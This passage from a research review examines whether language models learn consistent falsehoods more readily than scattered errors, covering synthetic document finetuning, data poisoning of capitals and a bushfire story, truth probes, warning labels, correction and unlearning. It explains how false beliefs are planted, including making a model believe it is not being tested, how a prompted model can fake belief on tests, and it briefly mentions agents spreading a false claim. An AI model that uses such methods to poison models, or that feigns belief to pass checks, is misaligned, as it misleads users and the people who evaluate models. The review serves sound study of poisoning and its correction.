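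One result contradicts the general pattern. Krestnikov built false rules that required storing 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, to test whether the truth does better as the falsehood takes longer to describe. The rule with one constant was as consistent as any in the main experiment, so the truth's share against it should have been about 50%. Instead, the share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and between 57.5% and 63.0% in the smaller models.

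Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule account for this. Perhaps some rules are harder to learn than others. Writing a(b + c) = ab + c skips a multiplication, so that rule is if anything easier than correct algebra, whereas a rule with its own constant requires the model to remember something extra. Whatever the reason, a model can favor the truth over a perfectly consistent falsehood even when the two appear equally often.

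The rest of the series contradicted the claim that the preference for truth increases with the length of the description. At 86 million parameters, the truth's share was 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the rules with 4, 16 and 64 constants. Krestnikov has therefore withdrawn the claim, which the series was meant to support. Krestnikov has also withdrawn the claims that models actively prefer a consistent falsehood (the apparent preference was an effect of shorter solutions) and that the preference for truth over random errors appears at every model size.

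Of the compression argument's predictions, then, the simplest mostly held, while the one that would have distinguished it from other explanations failed.

A consistent falsehood may do worse when it conflicts with other things the model has to learn. Two side experiments fit this idea, though both used only the pairwise test and should be read with caution. When Krestnikov added steps that checked the false results against other kinds of mathematics, the true version came out ahead in 60.5% of pairs at 86 million parameters, up from 51.4%, and in 70.9% in the smallest models, up from 47.2%. In another test, mixing in correct problems of other kinds raised the true version's score on differentiation from 35% to 56%, but a larger amount helped less.

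In another condition, the false rules did not fit together. Addition came out one too high and subtraction two too low, so nobody could combine them into a workable arithmetic. The truth won 49.0% of pairs against these errors, about the same as against the coherent rules. The result apparently depended on each error being predictable, not on the errors forming a believable system. For the Vellan Bridge, sixty pages agreeing on 1947 would be the important part, and the details about the postwar builder and the mayor would add little. This is a single result from the smallest models, but it counts against the idea that a supporting story is the main reason a falsehood survives training.

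### Changing the names in Wikipedia

To get closer to real text, Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced the names, dates and numbers in half of the training text. The consistent version used one list of substitutions throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". For the random version, Krestnikov drew a new replacement each time from names of the same type.

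Under consistent substitution, the models rated the true paragraph as more likely than the false one in 45.9–48.7% of comparisons, so switching the names did not make a paragraph less likely.

The true paragraph won about 70% of comparisons under random substitution. The March version was wrong to present this as a replication on natural text, because the 70% figure isn't evidence for or against a preference for truth. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, each with a long list of possible substitutes, so any particular false paragraph is extremely improbable. The true paragraph would win nearly every comparison even if the model had no preference for truth.

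Krestnikov tried to fix the test by using paragraphs with only one name, where the alternatives could be listed. Each paragraph had about 2,760 of them. Even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the real name only 5.6% of the probability, so the measure could not have detected a preference. The evidence that training favors truth over scattered errors therefore comes entirely from mathematical text, while the finding that it does not favor truth over a consistent falsehood has some support from ordinary prose.

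### Signs of the same pattern elsewhere

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments, although Krestnikov has published the code and anyone can regenerate the training data exactly. Some older and related work is relevant to whether training treats scattered and consistent errors differently.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of how strong models learn from weaker supervisors, compares scattered errors with consistent ones. The researchers trained simple student classifiers on a GPT-4-family model's internal representation of science questions, using some wrong labels. When the errors came from a weaker classifier that the student could imitate perfectly, the student copied them and ended up little better than the weaker classifier. When the researchers instead flipped labels at random, keeping the same overall label accuracy, the student became far more accurate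 than its labels. In a related test, they gave wrong labels to the longest questions, and models learned that error pattern especially fast.

Frequency can still explain this result, but errors splitting across different wrong answers can't, because a flipped label has only one wrong value. Random flips leave the correct label in the majority among questions of any given kind, while an imitable error can be the majority label wherever the weaker classifier usually goes wrong. A student that follows the local majority, whether or not it is correct, will discard the random flips and learn the imitable errors.

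Scattered errors may also do less damage inside a network than its answers suggest. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 after 112. They gave random wrong answers to as many as 80% of the training examples. The networks memorised the wrong answers, at first slightly faster than the right ones, and did poorly on new problems. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, the remaining network solved new problems almost perfectly, which shows that it had learned the true rule as well as the errors.

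Even at 80% noise, each wrong answer to a sum had only about a 0.7% chance of appearing, against 20% for the right one, so the right answer was still by far the most common. Liu and Lu did not test a consistent false rule. Such a rule would presumably leave its own clean pattern in the weights, and removing the exceptions would not show which of the two patterns was correct. Their method also requires knowing what the solution to modular addition looks like, and no equivalent solution is known for facts such as the opening dates of bridges.

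Together, these results are decent evidence that training removes scattered errors more easily than predictable ones. Most of the difference probably comes from how often the same error recurs, and a small remainder, perhaps five to nine points in Krestnikov's models, from a bias toward true answers that frequency can't explain. No one knows whether that bias exists in a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens.

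Krestnikov also did not try to correct the models after training. A falsehood that competes successfully with the truth during training may not be hard to correct later. The unequal mixtures give some reason for optimism, because a modest majority of false solutions was enough to make the models favor the false rule, and a modest majority of true solutions might reverse that just as easily.

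## Whether consistent documents plant deeper beliefs

Krestnikov's models learned false rules of algebra, which is very different from a chatbot getting an election result wrong. Synthetic document finetuning is closer to the chatbot case because it trains an existing model on machine-written documents that treat a false claim about the world as true. Safety researchers use it, for example, to give a model the belief that nobody is testing it. The method also suits the question of consistency because researchers control every document, so they can vary how much the documents agree and measure the effect.

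### One claim, 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues used 24 false claims in four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | Assad's government crushed the Syrian uprising of December 2024 |
| Events before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
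| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Each claim came with a background account. The Kansas account gave the result as 52% to 48%, attributed it to high turnout in rural counties, and described a six-week abortion ban that followed. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to fit the account, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chatbot from Meta, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. In most experiments, they planted only one claim in each copy of the model.

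This training differs from pretraining, mostly in ways that favour the falsehood. The 20 million tokens on one claim are about 20 times what Zhang and colleagues used for each of their comparisons. They made up about half of the text here, but would be only 0.00034% of the Olmo 3 training mix. The other half was general web text, so little of it can have contradicted the claim. The training also came after post-training, so no later stage could weaken the claim.

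Such concentrated exposure has side effects. Without the ordinary web pages, models brought up the claim where it didn't belong. For instance, an answer about careers in health policy mentioned the ALS drug from the planted claim. Models also often revealed the claim when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, because the documents contained far more expressions of surprise than normal web text does. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), who describe using the method at Apollo Research in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, found that one model ended 2–10% of its answers in gibberish. A falsehood picked up from scattered pages in pretraining would probably not have these effects.

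For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also tried to plant the same claims with two methods that use fewer resources. In the first, they stated the claim in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions written by Claude. In the second, direct editing, they changed a small set of weights so that a subject would lead to a new answer. This required them to break each background account into single-sentence claims.

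### Using a claim and defending it

A model that repeats a claim may still fail to apply it, so Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth, meaning how far a planted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They tested whether a model used the claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activations resembled those for true statements.

One egregious claim was that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes, instead of the usual 350°F. To test whether a model used this claim, the team asked it for a smart oven program, safety rules for commercial kitchens, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the team discarded unclear answers. Both prompting and document training led models to apply most of the claims, though less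 reliably when a practical task involved an egregious one. The document-trained models also kept to the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a claim and leaving the rest unchanged.

Prompting worked much less well when the models were challenged. The team told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. A model with the Kansas claim in its prompt then gave the true result, while the model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

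The debates with a second model show how supporting details can help a falsehood. In one, the opponent argued that such a narrow win could not have changed the law so quickly. The document-trained model responded by citing the rural turnout, the campaign's moderate message and the earlier court ruling that had blocked the ban, all of which came from the background account. But the opponent only challenged the story's logic and never cited the real result, in which 59% voted against the amendment. When a simulated web search returned the full true account, the document-trained model's belief in the false story fell substantially. A false account returned in the same way shifted the original model's beliefs about as much, so the models may have deferred to whatever the search found.

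Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false claim and the true one in at most 10% of cases, usually toward the truth on egregious claims and toward the falsehood on more plausible ones. In one answer, it wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but then chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues point out that current training may not teach models to question their existing beliefs, so future models could behave differently.

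A model might also pass these tests by pretending to believe the claim. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* reports that a prompt telling a model to pretend a claim was true scored 100% on all four of the main belief tests in earlier work on the method. It scored almost as well when it also told the model to doubt itself. In Slocum and colleagues' version, however, the pretending model often dropped the claim when told to scrutinise it. In scenarios where acting on the claim would hurt someone, it also gave up subtle falsehoods and false recent events much more often than the document-trained models did. This is fairly good evidence that document training does more than teach a model to play a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions, however, that planted beliefs may depend on role-play and context, and that checking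 for them is as hard as checking for any other belief in a model.

### What the probes could not separate

The team also used truth probes, which predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They trained the first kind on general knowledge. After document training, this probe classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It gave similar results when the claims appeared only in the prompt, so passing this test is weak evidence of a deeper belief.

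In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 facts they had not planted, trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, and tested it on the one left out. They reason that if such a probe succeeds, the model may still represent a planted falsehood as false even when its answers don't show it.

The probe detected most of the false claims. It missed all five about events after the training data ended, unsurprisingly, since the model had never learned what really happened. It also missed three of the five about earlier events. These failures are more worrying because the original training data contradicted the claims.

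Neither success nor failure by the probe is conclusive. A probe can separate two groups of statements without detecting truth, and this one seems to have relied partly on how surprising the documents sounded. Failure shows only that one simple classifier did not separate the groups. When the team left the planted true claims out of the probe's training data, the false claims about earlier events became easier to detect.

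### Which features of the documents mattered

The experiments that varied the documents bear most directly on consistency. In some, the team started with a poor set of documents that contradicted the background account in places, referred to it vaguely, and left placeholders for names unfilled. They then had Claude revise the set with a different aim each time. In others, they altered the finished documents or changed the number of document types.

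| Change to the documents | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| Closer agreement with the background account | Substantially stronger |
| Clearer and more direct support for the account | Substantially stronger |
| More realistic appearance | Much smaller effect |
| Real, invented or no named people and institutions | No clear difference |
| Everyday language in place of technical terms | Somewhat weaker on some tests |
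| More varied documents, same total number | Little change in direct answers, much wider use in related questions |

Training worked even though the original model rated most of the documents as obviously synthetic, so realism mattered little. Labeling the documents as false also did little to stop the model from adopting plausible claims.

The result for credibility seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that models favour newspapers over novels. In their experiment, though, the two styles gave contradictory accounts of the same person's life, so the model could favour one account based on its source. Here every document supported the same claim, so there were no rival accounts to choose between. On the web, where true pages contradict false ones, credibility could matter more than these results suggest.

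The variety experiment is probably the most informative. The team kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, the documents only paraphrased the background account. Models trained on these did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they applied the claim much less to related matters. This may explain why Tian and Rizoiu's models, which were trained on bare statements about capitals, passed direct probes while their decisions changed much less. It also suggests that a network like Pravda, which repeatedly publishes the same items, would change direct answers more than wider reasoning.

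### Agreement or repetition

Making documents agree with a false account can also make them state the claim more often, so the first two rows of the table may support the consistency view less strongly than they appear to.

Suppose that of 100 documents about the Vellan Bridge, 60 give the false year 1947, 15 give some other year and 25 give no year. An editor who makes them all fit the false account might end up with 90 that give 1947 and none that give another year. This makes the documents more consistent, but it also makes the false year 50% more frequent and removes the alternatives. A model that only matched frequencies would respond to both the increase and the removal.

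Researchers who use the method don't always separate mentioning a fact from not contradicting it. In a comment on *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, someone who had evidently worked with the method called consistency with the fact one of the most important properties of the documents, and counted both as part of consistency. Slocum and colleagues do not report how often each version of their documents stated the claim.

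Their tests with different numbers of documents help a little in explaining the improvement. On direct questions, the more plausible claims already did well with 10,000 documents. A quarter of a 40,000-document set is also 10,000, so a set in which only that share mentioned such a claim should have worked well too, and extra mentions may not explain the whole improvement. Removing contradictions seems a more likely cause. A document that accidentally gives the true fact slightly weakens the effect of the false ones, and Churina and colleagues found that answers closely followed the share of false passages. However, this would still be an effect of how often the true and false versions appear, and it would not show that a story gains strength because its parts fit together.

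One comparison did control for the amount of text. The team trained models on plain explanatory passages that stated the false account directly, using the same total number of tokens as the ordinary documents. The passages worked less well than the documents, so something besides directness and volume must matter.

None of the experiments used scattered errors, such as a different wrong oven temperature in every document, or varied only the supporting story. For the bridge, varying only the story would mean giving 1947 on all 60 pages and comparing a set that names one builder with a set that names 60 different ones. If the first set planted a deeper belief, repetition of the year could not be the reason, because both sets would repeat it equally often.

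### Plausible claims and brittle ones

Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave a claim before training predicted much of how it did on belief tests afterward. They measured this as the probability that the original model gave to the false option in two-way multiple-choice questions. A simple curve based on the logarithm of that probability had an r² near 0.6 for most of the belief tests, meaning it accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were less predictive. The r² is approximate because there were only 24 claims, but it fits the log-odds argument that an unlikely answer has further to move.

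Belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and belief in egregious claims kept rising up to 40,000 documents. Belief in plausible claims persisted when the team repeated a smaller set of documents while keeping the length of training constant. For one egregious claim, about a supposedly widespread programming habit, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

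Models' belief in egregious claims remained brittle even after training on the full 40,000 documents. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the team showed models the complete true and false accounts side by side, the models mostly rejected the egregious falsehoods.

A consistent set of documents could not make up for this. The inverse cube law conflicts with much of what a model has learned about planets and orbits, while a false opening date for a minor bridge conflicts with almost nothing outside the pages about that bridge. Some of Krestnikov's false rules similarly did worse when they clashed with other mathematics.

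The team planted six claims in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and belief in them stayed level or rose with model size. They suggest that larger models generalise better from small amounts of new text, which would apply to falsehoods as much as to facts.

### Spread to neighbouring beliefs

Correcting a planted claim may not undo any changes it caused in what a model accepts about related matters. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a smaller study of how planted claims affect related beliefs in two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The planted claims were false baking advice, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that mathematical results depend on location.

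For each claim, a truth probe estimated the probability that the model gave to 20 related statements and to their negations. For the claim about the dwarf planet, one related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula. The table gives the average change after training.

| Planted claim | Model | Claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking advice | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
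| Baking advice | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Variable mathematics | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Variable mathematics | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

Belief in the related statements rose for all three claims in the smaller model, but only for variable mathematics in the larger one. The smaller model also shifted on unrelated statements that should have stayed the same, so part of the apparent spread to related statements may have been general disruption. The dwarf planet claim is a weak test because both models already gave it a high probability before training.

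Training on the falsehoods also weakened the distinction between simple truths and simple falsehoods, such as the claim that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the larger model, the gap between the average probabilities for the two groups shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations barely changed the gap, which the post cites as evidence that the false content was responsible. But training on mathematics problems cut the gap to 0.75, so a narrow or unusual set of texts might be enough to shrink it. Documents in the same style about a true claim would have been a better control.

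Other researchers have also found less spread than Slocum and colleagues did. Højmark and Scheurer report that their models could often recall a planted claim when asked but did not use it in tasks where it was relevant. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), researchers trained models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the sentiment of the models' answers about those subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks.

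The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A program for a smart oven needs a baking temperature, so the task prompts the model to recall the planted claim. Few tasks require an opinion about the gig economy. A planted falsehood could therefore go unused in most tasks but still affect the few that depend on it.

### Claims supplied in the prompt

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger tested whether a model can come to believe a claim without training on documents about it. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 1,000 false claims, stating each document's claim in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new claims, which the training documents didn't cover, in the same place. For comparison, they trained 25 other copies of the model in the usual way, each on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

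An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 other claims, and to 86% after training on documents about 10,000 other claims. On questions about indirect consequences or rough estimates, the model with the claim in its prompt did nearly as well as the copies trained on documents about that claim, except on events after its training data ended.

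The copies with their own documents kept to the claim more often when a question assumed the true fact, or when a user objected twice and cited reliable sources. Documents about a claim therefore seem to increase resistance to challenge more than ability to reason from the claim. The supporting details may be the reason, as they appeared to be in the Kansas debate. But 10,000 documents also repeat the claim far more than one sentence in a prompt does, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of consistency from that of repetition either.

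Sutradhar and Roger also translated the models' internal activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false claim. In a copy trained on documents asserting one false claim, they were rare for that claim but not for other falsehoods. They were also rare when the model trained on many claims was given a new one in its prompt, which suggests that this model did not internally represent the new claim as false.

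This may not carry over to stronger models. A 27-billion-parameter model trained the same way went along with the claims about 90% of the time, but it was mostly following the prompt. The rate at which it showed belief without citing the prompt stayed at or below 20%.

The team also asked models whether various people, places and things were real, mixing in some from fiction, such as Hogwarts, and some the team had invented. Copies trained the usual way, on documents about a single false claim, lost much of their ability to tell the real from the fictional, while the model trained on many claims kept most of it.

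## Whether consistent falsehoods survive correction

A planted belief matters less if a developer can remove it easily. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary post-training leaves part of the effect in place, and most of the claims that Slocum and colleagues planted held up in debate. Developers and publishers can label the false documents, train the model on true ones, or try to undo what it learned from a known set of pages. Each method works in some cases, but nobody appears to have tested whether any of them works less well when the false documents agree with one another.

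### Warning labels

Mayne and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on documents containing a false story and warnings that it was false. The model's rate of belief in such stories rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Training on the same kind of documents without warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

Models can understand a warning that a document is false and still believe its claims after training on it. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to their documents stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy, but in training the notice weakened belief only in the egregious claims. Training the model to pretend that the document was true, in addition to telling it that the document was false, did seem to prevent belief.

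The way training works suggests an explanation. Suppose every document about the Vellan Bridge opens with a warning and then says that the bridge opened in 1947. To lower its loss, the model has to give 1947 more probability at that point. It could learn to do this only after a warning or everywhere. Both reduce the loss equally because every document includes the warning, but doing it everywhere is simpler.

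Mayne and colleagues found that models largely learned a denial when it was part of the claim itself, as in "The Vellan Bridge did not open in 1947". This fits the same explanation, because a model can learn to complete that sentence without becoming any more likely to put 1947 after "The bridge opened in".

Fact-checks often retell a false story at length and put the verdict in a headline or a rating. Training on such a page may teach a model the false story, especially if the verdict is a graphic that is lost when the page is converted to plain text. Consistent falsehoods are more prone to this problem because they take longer to retell. A fact-check of the bridge story might describe the builder, the mayor and the newspaper report in a dozen sentences and deny only the year. It would be safer to write that the bridge opened in 1931, not 1947, and to correct the other details in the same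 way. The risk is probably lower in pretraining than in these experiments, because training on ordinary true pages about the bridge would penalise a model for giving 1947 without a preceding warning.

### A game that depends on the facts

Further training is the most obvious way to correct a falsehood a model has learned, and Tian and Rizoiu tested it most carefully. They asked models for the capital of a country and also measured whether the models could use the answer in a game called Guess the Capital.

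Each round has a board of eight cities: the true capital, the planted false one and six others. The model never sees the board. It answers seven true-or-false questions, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. Each city appears in a different combination of questions, so each has its own pattern of seven correct answers. A program then picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so one wrong answer can't change the result. Because the program is fixed, its choices can change only if the model's answers change.

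The game did not appear in training. The team compared each poisoned model with its truthful control. In some experiments, they also trained a second truthful model with a different random seed to measure how often two truthful models disagree by chance.

Training on falsehoods had much less effect on the game than on direct questions. Across the eight models, the program chose the planted city more often than it did for the controls, by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. The largest fall was in Gemma-2-9B, from 88.1% to 61.7%, and less than half of it came from extra choices of the planted city. If some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, a third city can be the best match overall.

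### Clean text that never mentions the fact

The mildest correction, further training on ordinary text, did not make the falsehood fade. After 2,048 more training steps on statements about other countries, the number of answers that began with the planted city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. In single runs with larger models, after training on fresh background text, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences and Gemma-2-9B in all 12.

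Souly and colleagues, by contrast, saw a backdoor weaken under clean training. The two results may differ because of the kind of behaviour, the dose or the amount of clean text. But text about other countries would not obviously correct a false capital for France, because nothing in it makes "Berlin" a bad prediction after "The capital of France is".

Retraining on correct answers to the same kind of question undoes more of the damage, but not always all of it. In *Unveiling Imitation Learning* (2024), researchers trained LLaMA 2 on entirely corrupted instruction data and then on clean data. The model's scores recovered substantially on most benchmarks, but not to the level of a model trained only on the clean data.

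### True statements that restored the answer but not the decision

Tian and Rizoiu ran their main correction experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In each of three runs, they shuffled the capitals among 11 countries and replaced every true statement about those capitals with a false one. They then repeated the training with the true statements restored, using about 2.1 million tokens. The clean controls received the same correction.

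The correction worked on direct questions. The models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons, so they would have passed an ordinary audit. In the game, however, they chose the true capital on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. The corrected controls did so on 88.4%.

The detailed results point to models whose answers had become almost uninformative, rather than to false capitals that had survived somewhere inside them. The models answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was right and to 49.0% of the others. The program chose the planted capital on only 25 of 825 boards. The models did badly even on questions that put the true and the planted capital in the same group, where the right answer is the same whichever one a model believes.

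Before the correction, the poisoned models still picked the true capital on 81.1–93.5% of boards. Their accuracy collapsed after the correction, while models with no history of false training did not collapse. To check whether further training alone was responsible, the team trained other copies on the same amount of text without the true statements. Relative to these copies, the correction lowered accuracy by 67, 27 and 72 points more in the poisoned models than in the clean ones in the three runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a repaired answer can hide serious damage, but poor evidence that the falsehood itself persists.

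Even the finding about damage comes from only one small model and one subject. The team began with nine combinations of a model and a subject, such as atomic numbers or American postal abbreviations. They dropped six before any poisoning because the clean models could not play the game well enough. In two of the remaining three, the same correction pushed at least one clean model below the required 80% accuracy, so no sound comparison was possible.

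### When the truth had stayed in the data

An adversary on the web can add false pages but can rarely remove the true ones. One version of Tian and Rizoiu's experiment is closer to this situation, with 1,000 false statements about each capital alongside 465 true ones.

Here correction did far less harm. Poisoned and clean models both ended up preferring the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons, and the poisoned models' accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. They did better than the clean models in some runs and worse in others. The true statements may have preserved some connection between each country and its capital that the replacement training had broken. However, the two versions also differed in their assignments of false capitals and in numerical precision, so the true statements may not explain the whole difference. Several of the clean models also did poorly after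 further training, which makes small gaps hard to interpret.

Some effects of the false training remained after correction. The corrected models preferred the true capital by only about a third of the clean models' margin. When told explicitly to play as if the planted capital were correct, they chose it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models. The corrected models might therefore revert to the planted capital more easily if later trained on a small amount of the same falsehood, though the team did not test this.

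The 40 accurate pages about the Vellan Bridge may be valuable even if the 60 false ones lead a model to answer "1947". That model could be much easier to correct than one that never saw the true date.

### A story that outlived its number

The claim about Australia's bushfires is a better example of a falsehood with connected parts than the false capitals, which were isolated facts. It combined an inflated number with a false account of what the police had done. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on text that included 100 passages based on the misleading Facebook posts, 1.76% of the total. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

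| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the planted figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so an audit that searched for 183 would have missed eight of the false answers.

To find out which part of the posts was responsible, the researchers wrote passages that varied the count and the wording separately. Each passage gave either the true count of 24 or the false count of 183, and used either accurate wording about charges or the phrase "arrests for arson". The arrest wording produced false claims of arrests in 7 of 12 answers with the true count and 8 of 12 with the false one. The accurate wording produced none with either count. Correcting the number alone would have left most of the misinformation in place.

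Models trained on the misleading posts also repeated the exact number less often as training went on. When asked how many people the police had charged, they answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint but in only three at the end, mostly because they had switched to 133. Errors in applying a simple rule about whether the count exceeded 50 or 100 rose slightly, from 78 of 96 cases at the start to 86 at the end. Errors also rose in models trained on neutral text, from 55 to 68, so some of the increase came from the training rather than the falsehood.

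The experiment was small, with three training runs per condition and passages about a single story. Models trained on the misleading posts gave five, two and eight false answers out of 12 in their three runs. The models trained on the "corrected posts" never saw the false version, so this was not correction in the sense used elsewhere in this section. Still, they learned much less of the false story than models trained on the misleading posts, which makes rewriting false posts look more promising than labelling them. But half of their answers still gave a wrong number of charges, about as many as after the misleading posts.

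### Evidence in the prompt

A developer may not need to change a chatbot's weights if the prompt contains the right evidence. When Tian and Rizoiu supplied the correct legal categories in the prompt, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers they tested, though three still gave a wrong count. In a small trial with the capitals, stating the true capital raised one corrected model's score in the game from 43 to 55 out of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44. Neither prompt changed the model itself, so the improvement would not carry over to a user whose prompt lacked the evidence.

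The falsehood can also be in the context, where repetition makes it harder to remove. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a task in which several AI agents tried to arrange a meeting while others falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where agents had accepted the claim, the researchers asked again after deleting different messages.

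| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most influential one | 50% |
| As many as in the selected set, chosen at random | 41% |
| The set selected for its combined influence | 2% |

Each false message was enough to sustain the belief on its own, so removing even the most important one did little to weaken it. A chatbot that retrieves five pages about the Vellan Bridge might behave the same way if a filter blocked only one of them. However, this effect came from repeating one claim, and it happened within a conversation. It doesn't show that the weights store repeated claims as redundantly.

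### What happens in people

Psychologists have for decades studied a similar problem called the continued influence effect, in which people keep using a false claim in their reasoning after someone has corrected it. In the classic experiment, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire, including an explanation that flammable materials in a closet caused it and a later retraction of that explanation. In Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), more than 90% of participants who read the correction still referred to the materials at least once when answering questions about the fire.

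Participants relied on the misinformation equally often whether it was corrected immediately or later. This is evidence against the theory that people draw many conclusions from a false claim before the correction arrives and then fail to revise them all, since an immediate correction should then work better. Corrections helped when they offered another cause to replace the false one. A bare retraction leaves the fire unexplained, and people apparently prefer a discredited explanation to none.

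*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that a detailed advance warning about the continued influence effect reduced people's reliance on a false claim more than a general reminder that facts often go unchecked. Some influence remained even when participants received both the detailed warning and an alternative explanation to replace the false claim.

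In the bushfire models, as in these readers, a false account of what happened outlasted one of its details. The capital models differ from people in the warehouse experiments, who keep using the false cause. After correction, these models hardly ever chose the false capital, but they had become unable to play the game. People also remember the correction while ignoring it, whereas a model has no separate memory of having been corrected during training.

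The human research suggests a useful test of whether models also benefit from a correction that replaces the whole story. The test would compare two kinds of correction in training, with the same number of tokens for each. The first would state only that the bridge did not open in 1947, which leaves the postwar builder and the mayor's speech unexplained. The second would also name the real builder and describe the 1931 ceremony.

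### Unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain documents, without retraining it from scratch. Most research on them has concerned private or copyrighted text, where removing the information is enough. For a poisoned model, unlearning must also restore the correct answers the model gave before it was poisoned.

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested in *RESTOR* whether unlearning can correct falsehoods a model has learned. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions, such as Nelson Mandela having been born in the United States. Each falsehood appeared about 60 times. They continued pretraining Llama-3 8B on these passages, and in some versions mixed in correct facts about unrelated subjects. Then they gave each unlearning method the false passages,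 but no true information about those people.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights so that the false passages become less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same, but eases off as it succeeds. If r is the probability of a false token divided by its probability before unlearning started, the strength with which NPO pushes that probability down is

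2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. At the start r is 1, and so is the strength. With β set to 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the token has become a hundred times less likely. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, however unlikely the token already is.

The clean model answered 65.8% of the questions correctly. The table gives the scores after false training and after each method.

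| Unrelated facts added to each passage | After false training | After gradient ascent | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 49.3% | 63.1% |
| 1 | 50.7% | 42.2% | 64.9% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 34.9% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 44.5% | 38.0% | 63.9% |

NPO nearly restored the original accuracy, while gradient ascent made the models worse. In the version with four unrelated facts, NPO recovered the right answer to 73% of the questions that the models got wrong because of the false training. Gradient ascent recovered 21% and produced new wrong answers to most of the rest. Since NPO wasn't given the right answers, they must still have been in the weights. This is probably the most encouraging result on correction so far.

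Recovery may not extend to obscure facts. NPO worked best on properties that the original model had learned well, such as a person's citizenship, and often failed on others, such as the cause of death. A model that had learned little about the Vellan Bridge before it was trained on the false pages would have little to recover. The same is true if the false pages were in the corpus from the beginning, because the model might never have learned the truth.

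### Finding everything that has to go

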